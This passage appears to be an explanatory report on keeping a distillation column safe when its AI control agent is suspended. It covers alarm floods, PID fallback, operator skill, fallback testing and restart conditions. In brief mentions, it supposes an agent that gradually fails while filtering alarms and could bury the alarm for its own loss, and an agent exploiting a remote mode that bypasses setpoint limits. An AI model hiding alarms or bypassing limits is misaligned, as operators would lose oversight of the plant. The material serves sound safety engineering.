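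If the alarm stayed on until the agent returned, it would become a stale alarm, one that remains active for an extended period such as 24 hours. The IChemE Safety Centre uses a target from IEC and ISA of fewer than five stale alarms. In an 18-day withdrawal like that of Claude Fable 5, each affected agent would add one stale alarm for 17 days, so five agents would be enough to miss the target.

The mode display also helps at shift change, when an alarm from 03:13 may have been off the list for hours. IEC gives shift-change procedures and alarm review a clause of their own. For the column, the outgoing operator should go through these points with the incoming one at the screen:

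- which agent is off, since when and why
- what controls the level now, and what will take over if that fails
- which alarms the DCS or an operator has suppressed
- which of the agent's earlier setpoints are still in doubt
- who may approve the agent's return.

The operator also needs notice before the agent returns. Someone who has controlled the drum by hand for two hours shouldn't learn that the agent is back by seeing a setpoint move. The DCS should prompt the operator, wait for confirmation, and change the mode label when control passes to the agent.

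### People outside the control room

Several other people may need to know about the suspension, but few need an alarm. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford et al., 2019) notes that basic alarm systems may not deliver an alarm to the member of the operating team who has to respond. For the column, that person is sometimes the field operator. If the level reading is suspect, the console operator's first action is to send someone to the drum, so a message to the field operator's radio or handheld device could save a minute or two.

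The operators of neighbouring units should hear at once if their flows are about to change. During the surge, the unit that receives the distillate will get 32 m³/h instead of 20. If the column parks, that unit will get only 10. If its operator has to act before the change arrives, the notice is an alarm on that operator's console, with its own priority.

The control engineer and the shift supervisor need a message for every unplanned suspension, but a text or email is enough. The security team should get one whenever the cause is unknown or a data check has failed, because a network fault and an intrusion may look the same at first. Notifying the agent's supplier can usually wait until morning, unless other plants use the same agent and might have the same fault. These messages should go out automatically so the operator doesn't have to make phone calls during the takeover.

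### Alarm floods

The IChemE Safety Centre collected benchmark alarm rates from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition, so a site should check its targets against that one. The figures are for large plants with a central control room, and other sites may have to adjust them.

| Measure, for each operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
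| Average alarms in ten minutes, plant steady | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

The average target is based on an estimate that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. A flood typically begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can handle even ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple, such as a prompt to start a spare pump.

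A suspension can cause an alarm flood even if the fallback works perfectly. Alford et al. note that a single process event can set off many alarms at about the same time. In an invented case, the server behind the column's agent crashes during the surge. The PID level controller takes over correctly, but 14 more alarms follow the suspension message within ten minutes. If each takes ten minutes to handle, they would take 140 minutes in total.

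Engineers can sort these alarms by what the operator would have to do about each one:

| Follow-on alarms | Number | Treatment | Still sounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat lost; setpoint overdue; server not responding; server link down; agent login failed | 5 | Group under the suspension message | 0 |
| Flow controller changed mode; level controller changed mode; setpoint source changed | 3 | Log as events | 0 |
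| Flow differs from agent's setpoint; flow changing faster than agent normally moves it; steam use above agent's target | 3 | Suppress while the PID controller is in control | 0 |
| Condensate flow high; level rising fast; distillate valve not following its signal | 3 | Leave alone | 3 |

Grouping shows several alarms with one cause as a single entry that the operator can open. The mode changes should not be alarms, because they are a normal part of the fallback. The alarms about the agent's setpoint and targets need state-based suppression, in which the DCS enables or disables an alarm according to how the plant is running. A difference between the flow and the agent's setpoint is abnormal while the agent is in control, but does not indicate a problem once the PID controller has taken over.

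The operator now gets 4 signals in ten minutes instead of 15. That is above the steady-state average, but a surge counts as an upset, and 4 is well under the upset limit of 10. The suspension message is only an alert here, so each remaining alarm indicates something in the process that may need attention.

### The danger of hiding a real fault

The DCS could silence every alarm on the distillate line for ten minutes after a suspension, on the assumption that the flow will fluctuate while the controllers change over. This cruder rule would be easier to write and would work most of the time.

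But suppose the distillate valve sticks shut just as the PID controller takes over, with the level at 1.6 m. In the surge, 60 − 28 = 32 m³/h now accumulates in the drum, and the level rises by 5.3 m an hour. The column trips after 9 minutes, at 03:22, a minute before the rule lifts. The high-level alarm would still sound at about 03:19, because it belongs to the drum and not to the distillate line, but that leaves the operator less than 4 minutes before the trip. The rule silences the only alarm that would have shown earlier that the fallback couldn't work.

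An alarm can be safely suppressed only if, in the present state, it needs no response or the same response as the message that replaces it. Suppression should begin only when the PID controller is confirmed to be in control, not just because the agent is gone. If the PID controller stops controlling, every suppressed alarm should become active again at once. The DCS should keep logging suppressed alarms and show their number on the column's display. Alarms that warn of a trip should never be suppressed.

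Grouping alarms carries the same risk, to a lesser degree. If the server restarts but its link stays down, the group has to stay open and show the link as unresolved. An unrelated alarm on the same equipment has to sound separately.

The IChemE Safety Centre describes estimating the effect of such rules by taking the alarms of the past month or year and working out how they would have looked with the changes in place. For suspension rules, engineers can replay the log of every earlier suspension. They should count the alarms that would have disappeared and check whether any of them were genuine. IEC has a clause on monitoring for unauthorised suppression, which matters here because an operator annoyed by repeated suspensions may start silencing the resulting alarms without authorisation.

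### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The physical problem resembled the one on the invented column, although AI was not involved. After an electrical storm upset the plant, flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet was closed. The liquid overfilled the flare system, escaped from a failed pipe and ignited.

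HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, lists among the failures a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The control panel's graphics did not give the operators the process overviews they needed, and too many alarms made their response less effective. According to the official investigation report, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Even if they had shared the alarms equally, each would have faced about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate at which an alarm flood is now considered to begin.

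Cutting the number of alarms would probably not have been enough, because the valve indication was wrong. The operators also needed a display that made the error obvious. For the column, this display would show the condensate, reflux and distillate flows side by side, with the balance between them and the rate at which the level is actually rising. Operators would be more likely to notice a distillate valve marked 60% open next to a flow of zero on that screen than if the readings were spread across three.

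HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Operators busy with alarms may not notice that the time for an orderly shutdown is running out, which is a strong reason to print the 03:27 deadline in the message and have the DCS enforce it.

### When the suspended agent was sorting the alarms

An agent that sorts alarms is most useful during an alarm flood, so that is the worst time to lose it. On 29 July 2026, the automation company Emerson announced one for power and water plants. *Autonomous AI Agents for Industrial Automation Systems* (Mambet, 2026) reports that Emerson's Alarm Insight Agent ranks and summarises important alarms during an "alarm avalanche" and filters out the rest. A person must approve operational changes that Emerson's agents propose, but presumably not the filtering, since an operator who had to approve each hidden alarm would save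 no time.

Such an agent should be able to change only what the operator sees. The DCS keeps the complete alarm list, with its own priorities, and the agent supplies a display order and a set of alarms to hide. Each instruction to hide an alarm should expire after a minute or so unless the agent renews it, like the setpoints on the column, so that hidden alarms reappear automatically when the agent stops.

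In a hypothetical case, the alarm agent is holding back 60 alarms when the server fails. The DCS can first drop the 38 whose conditions have already cleared, keeping them in the log. Of the 22 still active, 2 are high priority, 4 medium and 16 low. The DCS should sound only the 2 high-priority alarms, because sounding all 60 would hide them again. It should add the other 20 to the alarm list silently, under a heading such as "Held back by the alarm agent until 03:13".

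If the DCS's own rules keep the alarm rate manageable after this agent is lost, an alert is enough. If the unsorted rate is more than one operator can handle, the loss is itself an alarm, because it is an abnormal condition that requires a timely response: someone has to bring a second operator to the console. In either case, the notice must bypass the agent's filter, as must the suspension alarms of every other agent. Otherwise, an agent that was failing gradually could rank the loss of the column's level control below a routine pump alarm.

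An agent that sorts alarms can also hide a bad alarm system. If the console receives 12 alarms every ten minutes and the agent shows the operator only 1, the plant appears to meet the benchmark, but only the agent is preventing a permanent alarm flood. Managers should therefore measure the alarm rate both before and after the agent's filter, and fix the underlying alarms until an operator could manage without the agent.

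The operator's habits are harder to measure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a 2012 study of a decision aid for nuclear plants that filtered out irrelevant information and put critical alarms first. Graduate students acting as operators made faster decisions and fewer errors with it, but the study did not assess their situation awareness, so it gives little idea of how they would have coped if the aid had stopped midway. Operators who normally see a sorted list should regularly practise with the full, unsorted one on a simulator, including during an alarm surge, before they have to pick out critical alarms themselves in a real suspension.

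## Running the plant without the agent for days or weeks

A good fallback keeps the invented column running overnight, but the agent may be unavailable for much longer. If the agent had depended on Claude Fable 5, the model's 18-day withdrawal would have meant that operators had to run the column without the agent for 36 twelve-hour shifts. Over that time, costs and imbalances that hardly matter in the first hour add up.

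The process usually varies more without the agent. A PID controller corrects an error after it appears, while the agent may have acted earlier on a change in the weather or in another unit. Operators can accept a temperature that varies by a degree or two if its target is far enough from its limits.

Flows between neighbouring units can also gradually become mismatched. Suppose another unit fills the column's feed tank, and an agent has been matching the flow into the tank to the flow out. Without the agent, the tank gains 0.5 m³/h. Nobody is likely to notice a gain of 6 m³ in a 12-hour shift, but if the tank has 100 m³ of free space, it is full after 200 hours, on the ninth day.

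The operators' extra work depends on the fallback. If the PID level controller is running, they mostly have to check it. If an operator has to spend two minutes correcting the distillate flow every ten minutes, the operator spends a fifth of the shift on this one drum.

Operators will have to make some decisions that nobody on shift has made recently, such as how far to cut the steam when the feed changes or whether the condenser can take more load on a cool night. The log records what the agent chose in similar conditions, but it may not record the reasons.

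### Moving targets away from limits

Suppose the liquid at the bottom of the column has to stay below 120 °C, because hotter liquid leaves deposits in the reboiler, the heater that boils it. The agent that sets the steam flow keeps this temperature within a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, a measure of its typical spread around the average. The company running the column wants a margin of three standard deviations:

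target = limit − 3 × standard deviation

With the agent, the temperature has a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, so the target is 120 − 3 × 0.4 = 118.8 °C. With the conventional steam controller that replaces it, the standard deviation is 1.0 °C, so the target should be 120 − 3 × 1.0 = 117.0 °C.

If the temperature readings are normally distributed, with a margin of three standard deviations they exceed the limit about 0.13% of the time, or two minutes a day. If the operators left the target at 118.8 °C after losing the agent, the margin would shrink to 1.2 standard deviations, and the temperature would be over the limit 11.5% of the time, or nearly three hours a day, even with the controller working normally.

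The calculation assumes that the average temperature equals the target and that the spread stays the same from day to day, but neither is guaranteed. If cold nights raise the standard deviation to 1.5 °C, a target of 117.0 °C puts the temperature over the limit for 33 minutes a day instead of two. Large disturbances also tend to be more common in plants than a bell curve predicts.

Engineers may not know the fallback's standard deviation either, if it has hardly run since the agent arrived. Readings taken a minute apart are nearly copies of each other, so a day of data contains less information than it seems to. If readings an hour apart are roughly independent, a day gives 24 useful values, and the standard error of the estimate is about

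standard deviation / √(2 × 24)

or 14%. An estimate of 1.0 °C after the first day could easily mean a true value of 1.3 °C, which would call for a target of 116.1 °C. After a week, the standard error is down to about 5%. It therefore makes sense to start with a cautious target and raise it as the data accumulate.

A margin of three standard deviations suits a limit that the process can cross briefly, such as one that guards against slow fouling. With that margin, the process would still spend two minutes a day past the limit, which would almost certainly set off a trip because a trip acts on a single crossing. For a trip, engineers should base the margin on the largest credible disturbance and how long the process would take to reach the limit.

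A lower target costs money. Suppose each degree of reduction leaves 0.5% of the distillate in the bottom product. A 1.8 °C reduction then loses 0.9% of 20 m³/h, which is 0.18 m³/h, or about 78 m³ over 18 days. If the limit concerned the purity of the product instead, the plant would probably use more steam, because keeping the product purer than necessary takes more reflux and boiling.

Energy use can rise much more if the fallback is manual. Yokogawa reported that its agent at Yokkaichi used 40% less steam than operators did by hand. Losing that entire saving would raise steam use by two-thirds.

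Improving the fallback recovers some of the loss. If better tuning reduced the steam controller's standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.8 °C, the target could rise to 117.6 °C, which would recover a third of the lost distillate.

### What the plant has to prepare

To prepare for running without its AI, a plant first needs a list of what the AI does, including whether it writes setpoints. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, ran a survey in 2026 on AI threats to industrial systems. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands to control systems, and respondents didn't know whether another 26% could. The survey report attributes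 this uncertainty to divided responsibility, since the companies providing the AI platform, cloud hosting and automation may each leave it to someone else to document what the combined system can do.

The operators then need a current table of setpoints for each production rate, feed and season. The table should give the fallback's own targets rather than the agent's recent values, because a target of 118.8 °C is safe only with the agent's tighter control. Engineers should review the table after every change to the equipment.

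Procedures also have to work without the agent. An operator can't follow a step such as "accept the agent's steam target" when the agent is suspended, so someone has to find every such step and write an alternative. The alternative might refer to the setpoint table and give the largest change allowed in an hour.

Extra staff are harder to arrange. Staffing one more control room seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Few companies would employ them just in case. A more realistic plan is to keep a list of people who are still qualified on the unit but normally do other work, such as trainers and day engineers. Six of them could cover the seat for 18 days by working six 12-hour shifts each.

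The plant also needs a rule for when to reduce load or shut down. Without one, each crew can make a reasonable case for carrying on until the next shift. The times below are invented and assume that the suspension continues.

| When | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| First shift | Column at normal load | Lower the bottom temperature target to 117.0 °C |
| After 24 hours | No firm date for the agent's return | Add an operator to each shift, and check tank levels and targets daily |
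| After 48 hours | Operators still controlling the drum level by hand | Park at half load until the PID level controller is available |
| After 7 days | PID level controller in control | Unit manager reviews the loop's performance and any postponed maintenance before allowing another week |
| Any time | No qualified operator for the next shift | Shut down in sequence before the present shift ends |

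Running at half load gives a tired operator 54 minutes, instead of 27, before a 25% surge causes a trip. But it reduces distillate output by 10 m³/h, or 240 m³ a day, compared with about 4 m³ a day for the lower temperature target. Keeping the PID controller ready is worth a good deal of effort if it avoids even one day at half load.

### How unused loops decay

A conventional controller's tuning can become outdated while the agent runs the plant, because the plant changes. Valves stick, instruments drift, and engineers replace pumps and alter pipework. If the controller were in daily use, an operator would probably notice poor control and report it.

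One harmless-looking change on the column shows how this happens. Many controllers express gain in percentages, as the percentage change in output for each 1% change in the measurement. Suppose the level instrument covers 0 to 3 m, the flow range is 0 to 40 m³/h, and the configured gain is 2.25. The gain in physical units is then

2.25 × 40 / 3 = 30 m³/h per metre

which is the value engineers chose earlier. A year later, a technician installs a flow meter with a range of 0 to 60 m³/h and updates the flow controller. The agent writes its setpoints in m³/h, so it works as before. But the unchanged 2.25 now means 45 m³/h per metre. When the PID level controller next takes over in a surge, it calls for the flow to rise by 1.5 m³/h each minute, above the 1 m³/h that the equipment downstream can tolerate. The rate limiter would hold the flow back, but the controller would no longer behave as its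 engineers had calculated.

Maintenance priorities add to the problem because a work order for a standby loop looks less urgent than one for a loop in service. The agent may also have learned to compensate for a sticking valve that the PID controller can't handle.

Running the fallback regularly is probably the best protection. In the chiller trials by Luo and colleagues, the rule-based program took over every other day, so faults in it would have shown quickly. The company might run the column on its conventional controllers for one twelve-hour shift a month. Over a year that is 144 hours, and at 0.18 m³/h the company would lose about 26 m³ of distillate.

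These runs raise the number of transfers from 12 to 24 a year, and each transfer carries some risk. But the operators can choose a calm day, and the agent is available if the fallback performs badly. The runs also provide new data for calculating the standard deviation.

### What surveys say about endurance

The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reports a US industry coalition's statement that only 15% of respondents to another 2026 SANS survey could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. This often-quoted figure doesn't directly measure how long plants could manage without AI, because the survey question was about a bigger loss than that.

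SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control by a DCS or SCADA (a similar system for equipment spread over a wide area). According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 15% said they could, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know. The other 11% presumably said no or gave no answer.

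When an agent is suspended, the plant normally keeps its distributed control system (DCS), including the PID controllers, the alarms and the operators' displays. The survey's 15% figure therefore probably understates the share of plants that could run for 48 hours without an agent. The size of the gap is unknown because the survey had no question about plants whose conventional loops have been idle for two years.

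It is also unclear how many respondents would do the manual work themselves. Help Net Security describes them as the people who would run the manual controls, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) calls them IT and security professionals. The second description seems more accurate. The previous year's edition, Christopher's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), was based on 330 responses, and the four most common roles among respondents were all in security.

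The 40% who didn't know may be the most useful result. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), a page by one of the survey's sponsors, lists it among the main findings. Security chiefs were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running through a complete loss of office IT, and 62% expected to run temporarily on manual controls. They were a smaller sample answering a different question, but few had tests to support their answer.

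In an earlier edition, from 2023, the SANS Institute reported that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan to run their engineering systems at reduced capacity or manually during a cyber incident. Such a plan doesn't have to cover 48 hours, so this result and the 48-hour one can both be true. In the 2025 edition, only a third of organisations tested or simulated recovery of their industrial systems as part of continuity planning, and 31% had site-level plans for cyber events.

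Help Net Security reports that 68% of respondents to the 2026 survey expected the loss of one or two veteran employees to delay their response or create severe operational risk. A plant that relies on its veterans to run the column by hand should check that they can also cover nights and weekends for 18 days.

### Norsk Hydro's manual operation in 2019

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept working through a long loss of its computers after ransomware struck its worldwide network on 19 March 2019. The company isolated its plants and switched to manual operation as far as possible.

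The cyberattack's effect on Norsk Hydro varied greatly between its businesses. A week later, Hydro (2019) reported normal production in energy, bauxite and alumina. Primary metal and rolled products were also running normally, but with more manual operation. Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shaped profiles, had fallen to about 50% of normal capacity in the first days and recovered to 70% to 80% by 26 March. Its Building Systems unit was still almost completely halted, according to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M – $41M in the first week after cyberattack*. Hydro said restoration could take weeks.

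Hydro estimated that the first full week cost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly in lost sales and margins in Extruded Solutions. It later estimated 650 to 750 million for the whole year, and recognised 187 million in insurance compensation in the fourth quarter. Hydro's *Financial statements and Board of Directors report 2019* (2020) gives underlying earnings before interest and tax of 3,359 million, about five times the estimated full-year cost of the attack.

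Hydro attributes the near-normal output to "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures", which can mean paper orders and telephone calls as well as people adjusting equipment. A European extruder told Argus Media that Hydro's European production of billet, the cast metal that extruders use, was largely unaffected after the switch to manual operation. But the extruder said Hydro couldn't ship the metal because it had no access to its clients' order numbers and delivery addresses.

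Losing an agent causes nearly the opposite problem. The plant still has its orders, addresses, email and maintenance records, but control of the process gets worse. Hydro's experience is therefore good evidence that people can keep an organisation going by improvising, but weak evidence of how well they would keep a temperature or a level steady.

Recovery also differs, because a plant that never had a copy of the model can't restore it once the provider has withdrawn it. Hydro cleaned its computers and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups, which was slow but largely under its own control.

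### How fast manual skill fades

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles on skills people had stopped using. Performance was on average 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that gap did worse than about 92% of people did just after training. Cognitive skills declined more than physical ones.

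Airline pilots show a similar split. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

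This suggests that a column operator will remember how to enter a distillate setpoint but may struggle to choose one. Practice should include working out flow balances, choosing targets after a feed change and spotting a false level reading.

It is much less clear how often operators need to practise. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. The US process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires refresher training only every three years, although the pooled studies found large losses of skill after one year. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but that is a regulator's judgement about a different job. A session every three months seems a sensible starting point for the column, and the site can shorten the interval if operators have lost skill by the next session.

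### Manual skill or a better automatic fallback

Full manual capability would mean every crew could run the column by hand for weeks. The best argument for it is that people can deal with failures nobody planned for, including a failure of the automatic fallback. Operators who can run the column themselves are probably also better at judging whether the agent is running it well.

However, this takes a lot of staff time. If 20 operators each practise for four hours every three months, that takes 320 hours a year, plus the trainers' time. Staffing the extra seat during an 18-day suspension takes another 432 hours. Even then, a person controlling the level by hand has less attention for everything else, and the level will probably vary more than with a well-tuned PID controller, so the targets have to be further from their limits.

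The automatic fallback is the better first investment for work that repeats every few minutes. Unlike operators, it doesn't tire during a long suspension, and money spent on tuning it brings a benefit in every suspension. However, it handles only the conditions its engineers foresaw, and it fails if its measurements are wrong or missing.

The company running the column should therefore maintain the PID controllers first, and have operators practise only the manual tasks that the controllers can't do: setting a safe distillate flow when the level reading is suspect, moving to half load, and shutting down. This would take perhaps half as much practice time as preparing operators to run the whole column by hand.

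This advice doesn't suit every plant. At Yokkaichi, conventional control never managed the butadiene column's two valves. Unless engineers can now build a controller that does, the operators' skill is the fallback, and the company has to pay to preserve it. A company that also wants its plant to survive losing its DCS in a cyberattack needs operators with broader manual skills anyway, and can split the cost of practice between the two purposes.

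## Testing the fallback and returning the agent to control

The company running the hypothetical column now has PID controllers to maintain and a few manual tasks to practise, but it still has to find out whether they work when the agent stops. A single wrong mode setting, or a stored value that suits only normal running, can make a fallback fail. These faults stay hidden until something triggers the fallback.

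### The order of the tests

The tests should start with the cheap and harmless ones, so that engineers find most faults before they involve the real column.

In simulation, engineers connect a model of the column to a copy of the control logic and remove the agent thousands of times, including during surges and equipment faults that nobody would create on purpose in a real column. The results depend on how accurate the model is. If the simulated distillate valve always moves as instructed, the tests won't show what happens when the real valve sticks.

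In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real DCS controllers, gateway and cables are connected to the simulated column. This reveals configuration faults, such as a device that doesn't enforce its setpoint limits or a flow controller that sheds to the wrong mode. Engineers can also unplug cables, and should do so at several points, because the DCS may register a break on the far side of the gateway differently from one on the near side.

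Engineers run commissioning tests on the installed equipment before the agent has any authority. The tests must show that the distillate valve can pass the 32 m³/h that a surge requires, and that the level signal reaches the PID controller with the agent's server unplugged. If the plant circulates water through the column before start-up, engineers can test level control with no flammable liquid in the drum.

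The next tests are planned suspensions on the live plant. The monthly twelve-hour runs on conventional control can count as these tests if someone records the results. They show how the real process behaves, but not how a crew reacts to an unexpected suspension.

Unannounced drills test the crew. The shift supervisor and an observer know about the drill, but the console operator doesn't. Most drills should run on the simulator. A live drill should suspend only an agent whose fallback has passed all the earlier tests. The observer should end it if the level passes a limit such as 1.8 m, or if another unit needs the operator. Nobody should create a surge or disable a fallback on the live column to make a drill harder.

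### Varying the cause and the state

Different causes of suspension test different parts of the system.

| Suspension | How to produce it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Unplug the agent's server | The 180-second timeout |
| Frozen output | Resend the last setpoint every minute with its old sequence number, and keep the heartbeat running | Whether the DCS rejects stale setpoints |
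| Revoked access | Disable the agent's login without blocking its writes | How long an open connection keeps working, and whether the fallback uses the same login |
| Partial suspension | Stop the level agent but not the steam agent | Whether the DCS restricts the steam agent |
| Untrusted command | Give the agent a false level reading, then have the security team cut it off | Whether the PID controller starts from 20 m³/h instead of the last setpoint |

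The result of a fallback test depends on the state of the process as much as on the cause of the fallback. During start-up, operators often return all the condensate to the column as reflux until the product is pure enough. Suppose condensate and reflux are both 30 m³/h and the distillate flow is zero. If the level reading fails and the DCS applies its preset distillate setpoint of 20 m³/h, the drum, which holds 9 m³ at its normal level, will be empty in 27 minutes. Tests at normal load would not reveal this problem. Start-up needs its own preset, which in this case is zero.

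Five causes and five states (start-up, normal load, half load, a surge and a change of feed) already make 25 combinations. A simulator can run them all, but some conditions need more testing than others. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a method for deciding whether to put a trained controller into service, concentrates its tests where uncertainty about the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions would most affect the decision. According to calculation, the PID controller can recover the column only if it takes over below 2.2 m. Simulated takeovers between 2.1 and 2.3 m are therefore most likely to reveal an error in the calculation, while a takeover at 1.6 m reveals little because it is expected to work.

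### Pass criteria for the column

Engineers should write the pass criteria before the test, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the column does. The criteria below are for a simulated lost connection with the PID controller available, in which the surge to 60 m³/h begins just after the agent's last setpoint.

| Measure | Expected | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the loss | 180 s | At most 185 s |
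| Step in output at the takeover | None | At most 0.5 m³/h |
| Peak level | 1.88 m | At most 1.95 m |
| Alerts and alarms in the first ten minutes | Up to 4 | At most 4, including the high-condensate alarm |
| Time from takeover until the level stops rising | 23 minutes | At most 30 minutes, with no second rise in the next two hours |

The limit on the peak level is stricter than the 2.1 m alarm because a controller that starts with the stale integral described earlier would peak at about 2.0 m. It would therefore pass a test that required only "no high-level alarm". The watch lasts two hours because a badly tuned loop can oscillate with a period of 77 minutes.

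A planned suspension on the live column is a much gentler test. An excess of 1 m³/h should raise the level by only about 2.5 cm, so the peak level is weak evidence of how the controller would handle a surge. The step in the controller's output is more informative, because a stale integral produces one even when the process is steady.

A manual fallback needs its own criteria. Under the takeover budget, the operator should have the distillate flow rising within 11 minutes of the signal, and the level should peak at about 2.13 m.

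### What a clean record proves

If each test has a probability p of failing, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Thirty tests without a failure therefore support a claim that the fallback fails at most 1 time in 10. This is the rate assumed earlier for the column, and the lowest a plant may claim for an ordinary fallback in its DCS. A claim of 1 in 100 would take about 300 tests, or more than 12 years at 24 transfers a year. A single failure also raises the number of tests needed for the 1 in 10 claim from 29 to 46. If engineers then change the fallback to fix the fault, they should probably start counting again.

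Medical researchers use the same rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions also apply to tests of the column. Engineers can't detect a 77-minute oscillation with a test that ends ten minutes after the takeover, however often they repeat it.

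*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, in discussing drug trials, that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 3 of the 30 tests took place during an upset, the claim about upsets depends on those 3. The 3/n approximation is poor for so few tests, but the exact upper bound is 63%, which is too high to give much assurance.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Thirty suspensions on calm Tuesday mornings, with the same crew and the same unplugged cable, are close to one test repeated 30 times. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that shows how much this matters. Let x be the probability that a test fails and λ the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. Then

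chance that all n tests pass = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent. A higher λ means that passes and failures come in clusters. For a fallback that fails 1 time in 10, the formula gives:

| λ | Chance of passing all 30 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 65% |
| 1 | 90% |

When λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the other 29 add nothing.

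Salako and Zhao also found that a long clean record can eventually reduce confidence. They calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the beliefs of a sceptical assessor who thinks the tests might be positively correlated. It rose as clean tests accumulated, peaked and then fell towards zero. Even a good system would probably fail at some point in an enormous number of independent tests, so if it never does, the tests may have been too easy, or the check that decides what counts as a failure may be faulty. This is a worst-case calculation, and the example used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Still, it's a good reason to examine the tests when nothing ever fails.

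The practical remedy is to choose tests at random from the conditions in which real suspensions happen, covering different causes, production rates, seasons, hours and crews. Conditions that can't be created safely on the live plant have to be simulated, and those results depend on the simulator's model of the plant. Test results from before and after a software change also can't automatically be combined, because Salako and Zhao's model doesn't cover updates that add or remove faults. If the company replaces the agent but leaves the PID controller unchanged, earlier tests of the controller may still count, but the tests of how the DCS detects a failed agent need repeating.

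### The 72-hour proposal

A proposal from the AI safety community would require a plant to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on error. The plant would measure how long it takes to reach safe manual control, stopping the clock when the unit is demonstrably stable. The example target is 30 minutes. It would also record its error rate without AI and the share of staff who had taken part in a drill.

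This is an argument rather than a tested standard. In the accompanying hypothetical exercise, participants expect to stabilise a distillation column in 15 to 30 minutes but find that they need considerably longer. No real crew took part, so the exercise illustrates the concern but is not evidence of how long stabilisation takes.

The best part of the proposal is the demonstration it requires. A 72-hour run covers six twelve-hour shifts, so it includes nights, several handovers and probably every crew, which a one-shift test can't do. It is still too short to reveal some problems, such as the feed tank that fills on the ninth day. The fixed 30-minute target makes little sense across different processes. It would be too slow during the surge on the column, which would trip in 27 minutes, while a slow process could safely allow hours. The target should be based on the time to limit. Control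 without the agent also doesn't have to be manual if a PID controller can do the job.

Without a trip, 72 hours of live running on the column would lose only about 13 m³ of distillate, at 0.18 m³/h. A trip that stopped production for a day would lose 480 m³. If a drill had a 1 in 10 chance of causing such a trip, the expected loss would be 48 m³, compared with about 5 m³ at 1 in 100. Restarting the column would add further hazards. At 1 in 10, twelve live drills a year would also place an expected 1.2 extra demands on the safety system, as many as the real suspensions do.

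Live drills are therefore worth doing only on calm days, after simulation and hardware tests have made a trip unlikely. For the column, one 72-hour run and eleven twelve-hour runs a year would lose about 37 m³ of distillate, which seems reasonable for regular practice with both the transfer and a longer outage. Drills for a reactor that can overheat within minutes and has no automatic fallback should stay on the simulator.

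### Conditions for restarting the agent

After a real suspension, the plant has to decide when the agent is fit to return. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, summarised by National Law Review, give the most specific official conditions for a restart. The agencies wrote them with AI developers in mind, particularly those working with unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", as The Vanguard USA reports, so a plant has to adapt the conditions.

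| Restart condition | Equivalent on the column |
|---|---|
| Rebuild from verified copies of the model, its software and its tool settings | Reinstall the agent from a trusted copy. If a provider hosts the model, check the version and rerun a fixed set of test cases |
| Fix or report any weakness the agent exploited | Close the gap, such as a remote mode that bypasses setpoint limits |
| Show that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work | Unplug the server, send a setpoint of 40 m³/h and use the operator's off switch |
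| Show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident | Replay the recorded data through the DCS checks |
| Document the decision and the remaining risk | The unit manager records what is still unknown |

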